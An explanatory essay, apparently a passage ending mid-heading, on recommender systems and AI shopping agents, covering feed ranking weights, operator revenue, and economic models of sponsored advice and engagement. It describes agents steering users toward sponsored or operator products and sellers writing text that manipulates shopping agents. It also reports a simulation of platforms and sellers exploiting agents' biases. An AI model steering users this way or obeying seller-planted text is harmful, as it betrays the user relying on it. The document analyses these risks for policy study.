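# Whose interests AI recommenders and shopping agents serve

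## How recommenders and shopping agents work, and who pays for them

A mediating agent is an AI system that selects, ranks, recommends or buys among options on a user's behalf. Most people deal with several in a day, such as the feed on a social network, the results page of an online shop, or a chatbot that suggests a hotel. The two main designs are recommender systems and shopping agents. A recommender system predicts how a user will respond to items and orders or filters them accordingly. Researchers built the first ones in the early 1990s to sort email and newsgroup posts, and such systems now order the feeds of Instagram, LinkedIn and X. Shopping agents are newer language-model systems that search for, compare and recommend products, and in some cases pay for them.

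People use recommenders and shopping agents because nobody can read a million posts or compare four hundred vacuum cleaners. For the same reason, users cannot easily check the results, and they do not see the options the system left out. The operator, the company that deploys the system and writes its instructions, has to earn money from it, often from someone other than the user. Whether these systems act in the user's interest therefore depends partly on how they are engineered and partly on who pays for them.

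### From a pool of posts to a feed

Evaluating every post for every visitor would take too long, so engineers split the work into stages. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Zou and Sun, 2025) reviews 228 industry papers whose methods had been tested live, and describes a typical sequence of recall, coarse ranking, fine ranking, and re-ranking. Fast methods narrow the pool, then slower, more accurate ones work on what is left.

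The code and documentation that X (2026) published for its "For You" feed show the stages. Retrieval collects recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts from the rest of the network. To find the second group, a model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, does the same for each post, and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked or muted accounts. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, estimates how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on each remaining post, from liking and replying to muting the author. The system combines these estimates into a score, lowers the scores of posts from authors who appear repeatedly, and selects the highest-scoring posts. A separate module inserts the ads.

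Recommenders base their predictions on engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes and replies. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes as input up to 1,000 of the posts a member has most recently seen, along with what the member did in response to each, and learns to predict the next action. It predicts actions such as liking, commenting, sharing and "long dwell", which means staying on a post past a set time, but not whether the member was glad to have stayed.

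Ranking then comes down to a weighted sum:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

An example with invented numbers shows how much the weights matter. Suppose a like has weight 1 and a reply has weight 10. For post A, the model predicts a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so A scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. For post B, it predicts a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, so B scores 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45. B ranks first, although the user is four times as likely to like A. If the reply weight falls below 5, A ranks first instead. Both orders use the same predictions, so better predictions would not settle which order is right.

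Instagram uses automated live experiments to tune its weights against a handful of company-wide metrics, according to Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Baseline and Incremental*. The core measures of visits and retention are sessions and daily active users. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), on ranking at Pinterest, describes each action's weight as reflecting its importance "based on business need". LinkedIn's key online metrics are time spent, which the new model raised by 2.10%, and the volume of likes, comments and reshares, which it raised by 3.52%. None of these metrics measures the user's interest directly. They do overlap with it, since few people return every day to a feed that bores them, but it is hard to tell how much.

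X's real weights resemble the invented ones. Social Media Today reported that the code X released in August 2026 gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply about 5, the same one-to-ten ratio, and gives copying a post's link about 20. Some weights are large and negative, including −234 for a report and −59 for a mute. Each weight is multiplied by the predicted probability of the action, so the report penalty can lower a post's score before anyone reports it. With the August weights, post B scores 0.225 and post A scores 0.15, but a predicted 1 in 3,000 chance of a report would push B below A. This gives strong protection against posts that people would report, but none against posts that people answer in anger and never report.

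Such figures go out of date quickly. In early December 2026, Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread on that week's code release, put the like weight at 0.708 and reported that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had risen in steps from 43.2 in August to 55.72. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* pointed out after an earlier code release in 2023 that frequent changes are normal across platforms.

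The predicted chance of a like depends partly on the post and partly on the viewer. On Instagram, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between that prediction and the viewer's historical rate of liking things. A 20% prediction is therefore barely above normal for a viewer who likes 19% of everything, but ten times the normal rate for one who likes 2%. Meta's engineers keep the raw prediction and add a second term, with its own weight, for how far a post exceeds a baseline. In one version, this term equals the excess when positive and zero otherwise. Live tests compared using neither term, each alone, and both together, and the combination outperformed both single-term versions in 11 of 13 comparisons. The added term helps measure what a particular post contributes, but the benefits Meta reports are more sessions and more daily users.

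### One purchase, step by step

A shopping agent works in a loop. Suppose a user types: "Find me a quiet vacuum cleaner under $200 and buy it."

By then, the operator has already given its instructions, usually in a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's message that the user normally never sees. The operator might use it to set the tone, limit the agent to certain shops, or have the model mention a partner's products first. The language model reads the operator's text and the user's request together and writes a search query.

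To run the search, the shopping agent makes a tool call, which is a structured request to outside software. Many agents send these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for calling outside tools and receiving their results. MCP can carry advertising as well as data. The shop's software returns a list with titles, prices, ratings and the sellers' own descriptions. A recommender system probably set the order of the list, and some entries may be sponsored options, items whose sellers pay for promotion or for a completed sale. So the shopping agent often starts from a selection that another mediating agent has made for the shop.

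The model reads the list, discards whatever costs more than $200, opens a few product pages to look for noise levels, and may search again. When it has enough information, it compares the candidates and writes a recommendation. If the user has given it access to a payment method, it places the order.

The operator influences the agent most obviously through the system prompt, but it also chooses which shops the agent can search and designs the screen on which the answer appears. It may reorder or trim the results before the model reads them, and may have trained the model further on its own data. A user who obtained the system prompt would therefore see only part of the operator's influence. LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* describes an agent that compares car insurance policies, negotiates and buys one. The customer saves hours and likes the price, but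 cannot tell whether it was the best offer or whether the agent had a reason to promote a sponsored one.

How much this matters depends on what the user delegates. With advice, the agent presents options and the user decides, so the user can still pass over a poor suggestion for a better one on the same screen. With delegated choice, the agent picks one product, and the user can check it before approving it but doesn't see the ones the agent rejected. With delegated payment, the agent completes the purchase under a general permission, and the user learns what it bought from the receipt. Each step removes a chance to catch a mistake but also saves the user more effort, which is often why people use an agent. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), an economic analysis of AI agents, argues that people will sometimes use an agent that makes decisions no better than their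 own, or even worse, if it takes them far less time. An agent that chooses a slightly worse product is therefore not acting against the user's interests if the user knowingly accepted that trade to save time.

Shahidi and colleagues also distinguish agents by who provides them. A "bowling-shoe" agent, named for the shoes a bowling alley rents out, belongs to the platform where the transaction happens. It has better access to the platform's data and may steer buyers toward what suits the platform. A "bring-your-own" agent carries the user's instructions from site to site, and they expect it to align better with the user. It does seem less likely to favor the shop. But few people will build their own, as Shahidi and colleagues admit, and an agent from an AI company still has an operator that needs to make money.

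### Who pays the operator

Operators draw on five main sources of revenue, and many combine several.

| Source | Who pays, and when | What brings the operator more money |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | The user, every month or year | Users who renew, and who cost little to serve |
| Advertising | Sellers, per view or per click | More time and attention, more clicks on paid items |
| Commission | Sellers, as a share of each completed sale | More sales, dearer goods, sellers with higher rates |
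| Affiliate link | A shop, when a user buys after following a tracked link | Purchases at shops that pay such fees |
| Own products | The user, as a customer | Sales of the operator's goods in place of a rival's |

Subscriptions come closest to rewarding providers for serving the user's interest, because a disappointed user can cancel. But a flat fee brings in the same amount whether the agent runs three searches or thirty, and each search adds to the provider's computing bill. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that prices may come to depend on how much computing a task gets, with a limited free version alongside a full paid one. Subscriptions can also reward providers for holding users' attention. Zou and Sun note that news and music services try to increase the time people spend on them, and make money from that time through memberships as well as ads.

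Commission creates a different incentive, which is to recommend more expensive products. Online shops typically optimize their recommenders for gross merchandise volume, the total value of goods sold. Zou and Sun observe that recommending appealing, low-priced items can hurt a platform's sales value if transactions stay too small. Yet those are the items buyers want a recommender to find. Even a uniform commission rewards the operator for recommending the more expensive product. At 5%, the operator earns $9 on a $180 vacuum cleaner and $6 on an equally good one at $120. An operator paid through affiliate fees also earns nothing on products from shops without an affiliate scheme, however well they suit the user. Nor do sellers pay operators for advising users to keep an old vacuum cleaner and change the filter.

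However, an incentive to skew recommendations is only a reason to check for bias. An operator on commission may still recommend honestly because it wants customers to come back, and Shahidi and colleagues expect doubts about loyalty to reduce demand for platform-run agents. Some operators also have policies that limit how they advertise. In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) found that as of May 2026, the official policy of the major chatbots with ads was to keep ads visibly separate from answers.

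### Principals, agents and three kinds of failure

Economists have a vocabulary for this situation. The principal is the party for whom a task is done. The agent is the party that does it and may have other interests. In the textbook problem the agent is a person, say a sales representative who would rather take the afternoon off, and the principal designs a contract to prevent that. (Lawyers use "agent" more narrowly.)

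Software fits the pattern awkwardly. As Shahidi and colleagues point out, an AI agent gets no enjoyment from money, so a sales bonus does not tempt it as it would a person. When financial incentives lead a shopping agent to act against its user's interest, they are generally the operator's incentives, and they influence the agent through instructions, training or design. The principal can also be hard to identify. Shahidi and colleagues use the word for anyone who deploys an agent, whether a consumer or a platform, so the principal of the assistant on a shop's website is the shop, whatever the customer believes. The standard here is the user's interest, because the user relies on the result.

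People want an agent to be, in the words of Shahidi and colleagues, "capable, knowledgeable, and faithful". An agent can fall short on any of these.

A conflict of interest makes an agent unfaithful when the operator gains from users choosing something other than what suits them best, and the agent favours those choices. This leads to steering, which means directing a user towards an option because it benefits someone else. Qiu and Mei propose measuring this kind of commercial influence as the probability that the agent recommends a product with a given intervention, minus the probability without it. If an agent suggests the operator's own vacuum cleaner in 60% of identical requests when its instructions favour that brand, and in 35% when they do not, the influence is 25 percentage points. This does not measure whether users were harmed, since the operator's vacuum cleaner might be the better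 machine.

An agent with a poor measure of what the user wants won't know what to serve them, even if its operator means well. Feeds are an obvious example, because a reply can express delight or fury and the weighted sum counts both the same way. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), researchers who collected the feeds of 715 American users in late 2024 found that X's algorithm tended to amplify posts at odds with the users' stated values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have outsized influence. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that this was no longer true. Bier called the reply predictor the largest contributor to ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger to draw a response, and said X had cut it by an order of magnitude after multiplying the predictor's weight by 15 for posts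 from friends. Bier gave no data, but the account fits the arithmetic of posts A and B.

Shopping agents start with a request in the user's own words, which is a better guide to what the user wants than clicks are. But people cannot spell out everything they care about. A user who asks for a quiet vacuum cleaner may also have a dog, a narrow cupboard and a dislike of one brand, and may not think of any of these until the vacuum arrives.

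Some bad recommendations are failures of capability, where the agent misreads a noise rating, invents a feature, or gives too much credit to a flattering product description. Sellers can exploit this weakness by writing text that sways the model without the operator's knowledge. This is easy to confuse with a conflict of interest because the seller profits, but it harms the operator as well as the user. Qiu and Mei conclude that different problems need different remedies, with disclosure for paid advertising, antitrust enforcement when a platform favours its own goods, and better security against manipulation by outsiders.

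The causes of a real system's recommendations can be hard to separate. An agent that keeps recommending the most expensive vacuum cleaner might be following an instruction, relying on a ranker that learned from past sales, or treating a high price as a sign of quality. The operator's income also affects how long a fault lasts. An operator that earns commission will notice a fault that favours cheap goods, because it reduces the operator's income, but may take a long time to look for one that favours expensive goods.

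## Economic models of an adviser paid by sellers

Long before software advised shoppers, economists studied paid intermediaries such as insurance brokers, doctors who accept gifts from drug makers, and shopping malls. Their models show when such an adviser will steer buyers and what might prevent it, and most of the reasoning also applies to shopping agents.

Suppose an agent must recommend one of two products, each worth $100 to the buyer. Product A costs $60, and its seller pays the agent's operator $2 per sale. Product B costs $90, and its seller pays $15. The buyer's surplus, meaning value minus price, is $40 with A and $10 with B. An operator that cares only about commission recommends B. But suppose the operator values each dollar of buyer surplus at λ dollars, perhaps because satisfied buyers come back. It then recommends A only if

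2 + 40λ ≥ 15 + 10λ

which means that λ must be at least 13/30, or about 0.43.

The threshold for λ is the difference in commissions divided by the difference in buyer surplus. A flat 5% commission would pay $3 on A and $4.50 on B, so any λ above 0.05 would protect the buyer. A uniform rate favours expensive goods, but only weakly when the cheaper product is clearly the better deal. Rates that each seller sets for itself are more dangerous for buyers. The same formula also limits the buyer's loss, since an operator with a λ of 0.5 will not sacrifice more than $26 of a buyer's surplus to earn an extra $13.

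λ might come from repeat business. Suppose each extra dollar of surplus makes a buyer one percentage point more likely to return. If a returning buyer is worth $20 to the operator, λ is 0.20 and the operator recommends B; at $50, λ is 0.50 and it recommends A. However, buyers respond only to what they notice. Someone who pays $90 for B and likes it is $10 ahead and may never learn that A existed. If only one buyer in four learns about A, a λ of 0.80 has the same effect as 0.20.

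At a λ of 0.20, A's seller can win the recommendation by raising its commission from $2 to $9. B's seller may then raise its own, so the outcome depends on how sellers compete for the adviser.

### Competing commissions

Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, model that contest. Two sellers offer products, only one of which suits a given buyer. The buyer doesn't know which. The adviser has some private information, which amounts to a probability q that A is the right one. The adviser also loses an amount w from an unsuitable sale, whether through a fine, lost business or a bad conscience. With commissions f<sub>A</sub> and f<sub>B</sub>, the adviser recommends A when

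q ≥ 1/2 − (f<sub>A</sub> − f<sub>B</sub>) / 2w

If A pays $8 more than B and w is $20, the cut-off is 0.30, so the adviser can recommend A even when B is more than twice as likely to suit the buyer. If w is $80, the cut-off is 0.45, and the $8 makes little difference.

When both products cost the same to make, the sellers end up paying equal commissions and the cut-off returns to one half. The adviser then recommends whichever product is more likely to suit the customer, however little the adviser cares about suitability. Advisers who care less only collect larger commissions. This is the best case for competition as a safeguard, but it is fragile.

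Inderst and Honda's *Nonlinear Incentives and Advisor Bias* finds that sellers who can offer bonuses, rather than only a fixed amount per sale, will do so, and that advice then becomes biased even between identical sellers. For example, an adviser one sale short of a $1,000 bonus from seller A has a strong reason to recommend A to the next buyer, whoever that is. Making the adviser more liable for bad advice does little to help in their model, because sellers respond by raising the bonus and cutting the ordinary commission.

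Unequal costs also tilt the advice, because the seller with lower costs earns more on each sale, pays a higher commission and gets more recommendations. Inderst and Ottaviani regard part of this tilt as desirable, since commissions lead the adviser to take account of cost differences it would otherwise ignore. If A is $10 cheaper to make than B, and a suitable product is worth $50 more to the buyer than an unsuitable one, it is efficient to recommend A whenever the probability that it suits the buyer is above 0.40.

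But "efficient" here refers to the total gain of buyers, sellers and adviser, so the results show whether commissions waste resources, not whether they serve the user. In this model, sellers set prices equal to what a buyer expects the recommended product to be worth, so buyers get no surplus on average under any of the policies. The saving from the cheaper product goes to the sellers and the adviser.

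Commissions can also hurt buyers through prices, even when the advice is sound. In Armstrong and Zhou's *Paying for Prominence* (2011), sellers pay a salesman to promote their product ahead of a rival's. The commission adds to the cost of each sale, which pushes up retail prices. If two equal sellers each pay $15, their influence on the salesman may cancel out, but both still have to recover the $15.

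### What disclosure and reputation do

In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, requiring sellers to disclose commissions always lowers them. A seller that raises a hidden commission gets more recommendations without having to lower its price. If buyers can see the increase, they trust the recommendation less and will pay less for the product, so the seller has less reason to raise the commission.

Whether disclosure improves the advice depends on how much the adviser cares about suitability (w). Disclosure weakens both sellers' incentives to pay commissions, but it weakens the low-cost seller's more. Under disclosure, a seller must consider what its product is worth to the most doubtful buyer that a higher commission wins over, and because the low-cost seller has the larger share, that buyer is already a poor match for its product. Disclosure therefore moves recommendations towards the high-cost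 seller. This helps when the adviser cares little about suitability, because hidden commissions then give the low-cost seller too many sales. It makes the advice worse when the adviser cares a lot, because the low-cost seller then has too few sales even without disclosure. According to Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers*, disclosure is good policy where a broker's future reputation does not matter.

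If commissions are hidden, a larger fine for unsuitable advice raises efficiency up to a point and then lowers it, but under full disclosure any fine lowers efficiency. If a cap on commissions is low enough to bind both sellers, the adviser recommends products on suitability alone. With disclosed commissions, this counts as a loss in the model because the advice no longer reflects production costs, though a buyer who wants the best match might welcome it.

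These conclusions depend on buyers seeing every payment and working out exactly how far to discount the advice. Inderst and Ottaviani acknowledge that sellers can hide incentives in research fees or training courses at expensive resorts. A "sponsored" label on a chatbot's answer gives buyers even less information, since it does not state the amount. Experiments can test how shoppers respond to such labels. In the model, disclosure also reduces what an adviser can earn by becoming better informed, which discourages the adviser from investing in that knowledge.

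Reputation gives an adviser a financial reason to be honest, because bad advice puts future income at risk. In one version of the model, an adviser whose customer ends up with an unsuitable product loses the licence to advise, and with it all later commissions. Higher future commissions therefore make present advice more honest, while an adviser who is in a shrinking market or about to leave the market gives worse advice. The model assumes that everyone can see after each sale whether the product was suitable. But the owner of a new vacuum cleaner learns only whether it is quiet, not whether the agent passed over a better one.

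### Sending buyers the long way round

An adviser can also profit by wasting the buyer's time. Hagiu and Jullien (2007), in *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?*, begin with the examples of shops that put bread and milk at the back and malls that place escalators far apart. In their model, a single intermediary knows which of two stores each buyer prefers and decides how often to send buyers to their preferred store first. Each visit takes the buyer time and effort, and the intermediary earns money from it.

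An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. There are 1,000 buyers, whose cost per visit is spread evenly from $0 to $10. Each buyer gets $10 of value from a favourite store and $2 from the other store. The intermediary earns $1 when a buyer visits the favourite and $3 when the buyer visits the other.

With perfect recommendations, all 1,000 buyers take part. The 200 whose visits cost less than $2 go to both stores anyway, and the other 800 stop after the first. The intermediary earns $1,600. If it instead sends half of all buyers to the wrong store first, buyers expect this, and those whose visits cost more than about $7.33 stay away. The remaining 733 all still reach their favourite store, but 267 who would otherwise have visited only that store now visit the other one first. Revenue rises by a third to $2,133, although the number of buyers falls by 27%.

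Diversion is profitable in this example whenever the less wanted store brings in more revenue per visit than the favourite. This fits ad-funded services well, because the content people come for often earns little and ads bring in nearly all the revenue.

Charging users for access weakens the motive to divert them, because the platform also loses a fee with each buyer who leaves. In the example, diversion becomes unprofitable once the fee exceeds $2 per user, assuming the fee itself deters no one. Hagiu and Jullien (2013), in *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition*, also find weaker incentives to divert at platforms that charge consumers for access. This gives some theoretical support to the idea that subscriptions align an operator's interests more closely with those of its users, though in the earlier paper fees alone do not always end diversion. Owning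 the stores does not always end it either, because a retailer that controls both layout and prices can still gain by leading customers past goods they did not come for.

A seller that advises its own customers can give bad advice even without a commission. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) studies a monopolist that recommends its product individually to people with different tastes, and gives conditions under which the monopolist recommends purchases that reduce total welfare.

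Whether competition between intermediaries helps buyers depends on whether the intermediaries compete for buyers or for stores. Hagiu and Jullien compare two extreme cases. If every store is available through both intermediaries and each buyer picks only one, the intermediaries compete for buyers and diversion disappears. If each store signs up with only one intermediary and buyers can use both at no cost, the intermediaries compete for stores and choose the level of diversion that suits the stores. Shopping agents would be close to the first case if they all searched the same shops and most people used only one agent. Exclusive deals with sellers would move the market towards the second.

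Two assumptions matter when applying this model to AI. The first is that buyers who go to the wrong store still reach their favourite eventually, whereas a shopping agent with permission to pay may buy the wrong product and stop there. The second is that buyers know how accurate the recommendations are. If they could not observe this, the intermediary would be tempted to divert more people than it had announced, buyers would expect it to do so, and the recommendations could not stay more accurate than chance. An operator that could prove its recommendations were honest would therefore benefit from doing so.

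### When bias leaves buyers no worse off

Steering does not always harm the buyer. One reason, according to Hagiu and Jullien, is that steering sends each store more visitors who are only mildly interested in its goods, and the store may cut prices to win them over.

In *A Model of Biased Intermediation*, de Cornière and Taylor argue that the effect of bias depends on whether the payoffs of sellers and buyers are congruent or conflicting. Payoffs are congruent when what makes a sale more profitable for the seller also makes the product better for the buyer. In that case, the favoured seller invests more than its rival, and buyers can end up better off than with unbiased advice. Payoffs conflict when the seller gains at the buyer's expense, as with a higher price. The favoured seller then charges more, and buyers lose.

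An app store's favouritism could encourage investment. For example, an app maker might consider a $30,000 improvement that would add $4 to its ad income per user and $5 to each user's enjoyment. With 5,000 users, the improvement would bring in $20,000, so the company would not make it. If the store's biased ranking raised the number of users to 8,000, the improvement would bring in $32,000 and become worthwhile. The 8,000 users would gain $40,000 in total, but 3,000 of them would have an app that would not otherwise have been their first choice. Users as a group would still benefit if the mismatch cost each of those 3,000 less than about $13.

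This suggests that not all favouritism is harmful, but favouritism by a typical shopping agent is more likely to be. The agent chooses among finished products at posted prices, so a seller that can count on its recommendation has an obvious reason to raise the price. De Cornière and Taylor also find that the usual remedies for a biased intermediary work differently in the two settings, so a regulator would need to know which one applies.

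### What changes when the adviser is an AI agent

Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to improve many markets. An agent that can compare every offer makes searching easier, so demand moves to products that are better value. Producers then get a clearer signal of what people want and have more reason to supply it. Shahidi and colleagues also expect capable agents to resist nudges and uninformative advertising. Firms that profit from customers' mistakes, such as choosing the wrong phone contract, would lose some of that income.

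They also give reasons for caution. Price differences between sellers largely persisted after the internet arrived, although many economists had predicted they would disappear. Products differ, so easier searching can lead to better matches at higher prices, and sellers found new ways to make offers hard to compare. Sellers could use the same tactics on agents. Agents could also overwhelm a market, as happened when automated writing tools let applicants flood employers with job applications. An agent that knows its user well could reveal how much the user is willing to pay, so Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents may sometimes withhold information to get a better price.

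Shahidi and colleagues offer a reasoned forecast without a formal model. They suggest that if extra quality soon stops mattering much to users, agents may compete as search engines do and become fully ad-supported. Hagiu and Jullien's results make this outcome look worse for users. Competition would have driven the access fee to zero and removed one of the main restraints on diversion, so users would get the agent for free but pay more through its recommendations.

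The forecast also assumes that agents will be hard to fool. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) assumes instead that agents have predictable biases that others can learn to exploit.

### Vertical tacit collusion

Affonso models "vertical tacit collusion" between a platform and its sellers. The platform controls the order of the products and awards badges such as "Top Pick", while the sellers write the descriptions and bid for better positions. Without communicating, both sides in the model find by trial and error that they earn more by exploiting the same weaknesses in the buyer's agent. In ordinary, horizontal collusion, rival sellers keep prices high together, and each is tempted to undercut the rest. The platform and the sellers are not rivals, so neither side is tempted to defect.

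The simulated market has six sellers. Quality runs from 0.90 down to 0.20 and price from 0.49 down to 0.32, so the best product gives the buyer a surplus of 0.41 and the worst a loss of 0.12. The agent scores each product as 0.15 times its quality minus 0.30 times its price, plus bonuses for its position, a badge and a cleverly written description. The agent is more likely to choose a product with a higher score. Affonso based the bonuses on published measurements of language models' biases, including tests of shopping agents built on 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. The platform and the sellers adjust their behaviour with Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. The results are averages over 100 trials of 20,000 rounds each.

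| Who adapts | Buyer's average surplus | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | none |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When both sides adapt, buyers lose 37.1%, which is 19.7 percentage points more than the 17.4% sum of the separate effects. Affonso attributes the difference to the two strategies reinforcing each other. The platform decides which products get the favourable positions, and the sellers' descriptions turn those positions into sales. Position matters most, since buyers still lose 29.4% with only the position bonuses switched on.

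The extra harm persists under several other learning methods and with different numbers of sellers. But some of the comparisons do not support the paper's interpretation of them.

The platform earns only a share of the winning seller's bid. In the platform-only condition, sellers always bid zero, so the platform earns nothing whatever it does. The 27% loss in that condition therefore cannot come from the platform learning a profitable strategy. The 19.7-point figure depends on that loss, so it is not a sound measure of how much the two strategies reinforce each other.

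Affonso attributes the gain in the sellers-only condition to better sellers having more money to spend on persuasive descriptions, but such descriptions cost nothing in the published model. A simpler explanation is that persuasive descriptions work best near the top of the list, where a quality ranking puts the best products. If all six sellers exaggerate as much as they can and the best product carries the badge, the published formula gives buyers about 0.34, almost the same as the reported 0.333.

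The baseline is also odd because the agent can hardly tell good products from bad. The best and worst products differ by only 0.054 in its score, while being placed first adds a bonus of 1.30. The best product wins 61% of the time in the baseline because the platform puts it where the agent is biased to look. Without any bonuses, the agent would choose almost at random and leave the buyer about 0.14, less than the 0.191 that remains when the platform and sellers both exploit the agent. Affonso shows that removing the biases removes nearly all the harm from exploitation, but in this model it would also remove most of the benefit of shopping with the agent. A realistic remedy would also have to make the agent better at judging products. When Affonso triples the weight on quality, the loss from joint exploitation falls to 15.7%.

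"Collusion" is a doubtful name for the result, which looks more like a costly contest that the platform runs than a scheme from which both sides profit. The platform goes from earning nothing to earning 0.027 per round, and the worst seller's profit more than triples. But sellers as a group lose 21.5% of their profits because they bid against each other for positions, and the best seller loses 41%.

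Affonso's claim that the platform acts as a gatekeeper has better support. When Affonso fixed the ranking rule and let only the sellers adapt, their efforts helped buyers as long as bids made up no more than two-thirds of the ranking score. When bids alone decided the order, the sellers' efforts cut buyers' surplus by 69%. Affonso describes this as a sharp threshold but tested no bid weights between two-thirds and one, so the change could be gradual. Either way, giving quality some weight in the ranking protected buyers in these runs.

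This model lacks most of the restraints in the older ones. Prices are fixed, there is no rival platform, and buyers keep coming back however badly the agent serves them, so the platform's λ is zero. The main results also leave out the sales commission that real marketplaces usually charge. When Affonso adds a commission of 15% or 20%, the buyers' loss falls from 37% to 10%. Affonso attributes this to thinner seller margins. The model's prices may also contribute, because its better products cost more and a platform that takes a share of the price earns more when they sell.

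## What behaviour does and does not reveal about a user's interests

In the models of paid advice, somebody gains when the user gets a worse recommendation. But even an operator that takes no money from sellers and wants only to serve its users has to find out what they want, and most of its evidence is a record of what they did. The usual assumption, which economists call revealed preference, is that people choose what they prefer, so their choices show their preferences.

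Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how assuming that behaviour reveals what users want can lead a well-meaning platform to harm them. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl.

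### Two selves on one platform

The model splits the user into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a long-run self, which looks ahead and decides whether to visit at all. The user goes through a stream of items, such as posts or videos. Four quantities determine what happens:

- Value (v̄) is the average benefit of an item to the long-run self, for as long as that self wants more.
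- The outside option (W) is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- Span (q) is the probability, after each item, that the long-run self still wants another.
- Moreishness (p) is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. When it does, the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

A session has two phases. At first the long-run self wants to be there. This phase ends after each item with probability 1 − q, so it lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v̄ − W. Then the long-run self has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of them costs W, because the user gets nothing from it and could have been doing something else. Adding the phases gives

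expected session length T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected long-run utility S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the long-run self foresees this and the user stays away.

The platform observes T but not S. Suppose v̄ = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, and the platform can change only how moreish its content is.

| Moreishness (p) | Average session, in items | Long-run utility |
|---|---|---|
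| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Raising moreishness (p) from 0 to 0.75 makes sessions two and a half times as long and cuts the user's benefit by three-quarters. In live tests, each increase up to 0.8 would look like an improvement, but above that level users would abruptly leave. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero utility.

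The platform in the model aims at its users' welfare but harms them because it fails to account for their impulsive selves. A well-meaning outsider would make the same mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in that re-ranked a feed using only the user's past activity would also favour whatever held the user longest. Replacing ads with subscriptions would therefore not solve the problem by itself.

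### When engagement is a good guide

Content that appeals to impulse can also be better content. Suppose value rises with moreishness, so v̄ = 3 + 2p, and the other numbers stay the same. As p goes from 0 to 0.5, sessions grow from two items to three and utility rises from 4 to 5, so longer sessions go with higher utility. Beyond 0.5, utility falls while sessions keep getting longer. Sessions peak at about nine and a half items, when p is about 0.88 and utility has fallen to zero.

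Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best content or have a longer span and a lower value. A longer span can mislead the platform even when the user has no impulsive self. For example, one clear repair video worth 5 to the viewer gives a session of one item and a utility of 4. A platform that maximises engagement would instead pick a padded series worth 2 per episode, with a span of 0.5, because it gives a session of two episodes, even though its utility is only 2.

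Engagement is a good guide to a user's interests when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. Suppose that moreishness (p) never exceeds 0.05, that value (v̄) stays between 2.9 and 3.1, and that sessions on the best possible feed average two items. By the paper's formula, maximising engagement then lowers the user's utility by at most about 0.56, out of about 4.

A platform cannot tell from session lengths alone which situation it is in, but other evidence can help. The long-run self decides whether to visit, so longer sessions combined with fewer visitors are a warning. On this view, Instagram's count of daily active users is better evidence of welfare than LinkedIn's measure of time spent. The count is weaker evidence when people arrive through embedded posts on other sites, because they never decided to visit. Platforms can also insert suggested breaks. If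 many users leave as soon as a break appears, impulse was probably keeping them there. If surveyed satisfaction rises with session length and later falls, the content probably has both high value and high moreishness.

The model assumes that users can accurately estimate what a visit is worth to them. People who underestimate p would keep visiting even when it left them worse off, and this harm would not show up in the number of visitors.

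### Why worthy recommendations can fail

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) explain in *Recommendation and Temptation* why a platform that distrusts engagement often fails when it simply recommends whatever is best for the user. One of them once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, from Netflix's DVD service and sent it back unwatched four months later.

In one model, each item has enrichment, which is what the user really wants from it, and temptation, which is its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest weighted average of the two, and the options include activities off the platform.

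Suppose a user picks whichever option scores highest when enrichment counts for 40% and temptation for 60%. A documentary with an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 1 scores 4.2, scrolling on another app (1 and 7) scores 4.6, and a good comedy (6 and 6) scores 6. If the platform recommends only the documentary, the user scrolls instead and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends the comedy, the user gets 6. But if the user would otherwise study for an exam (9 and 2, which scores 4.8), the comedy draws them away from something more enriching, and the platform should recommend nothing.

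To use this method, a platform has to estimate enrichment and temptation separately. Anwar and colleagues do this by comparing ratings with choices, assuming that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. They expect the model to suit Netflix and YouTube better than social feeds, where users consume a post almost as soon as they see it.

### Which self should a system serve?

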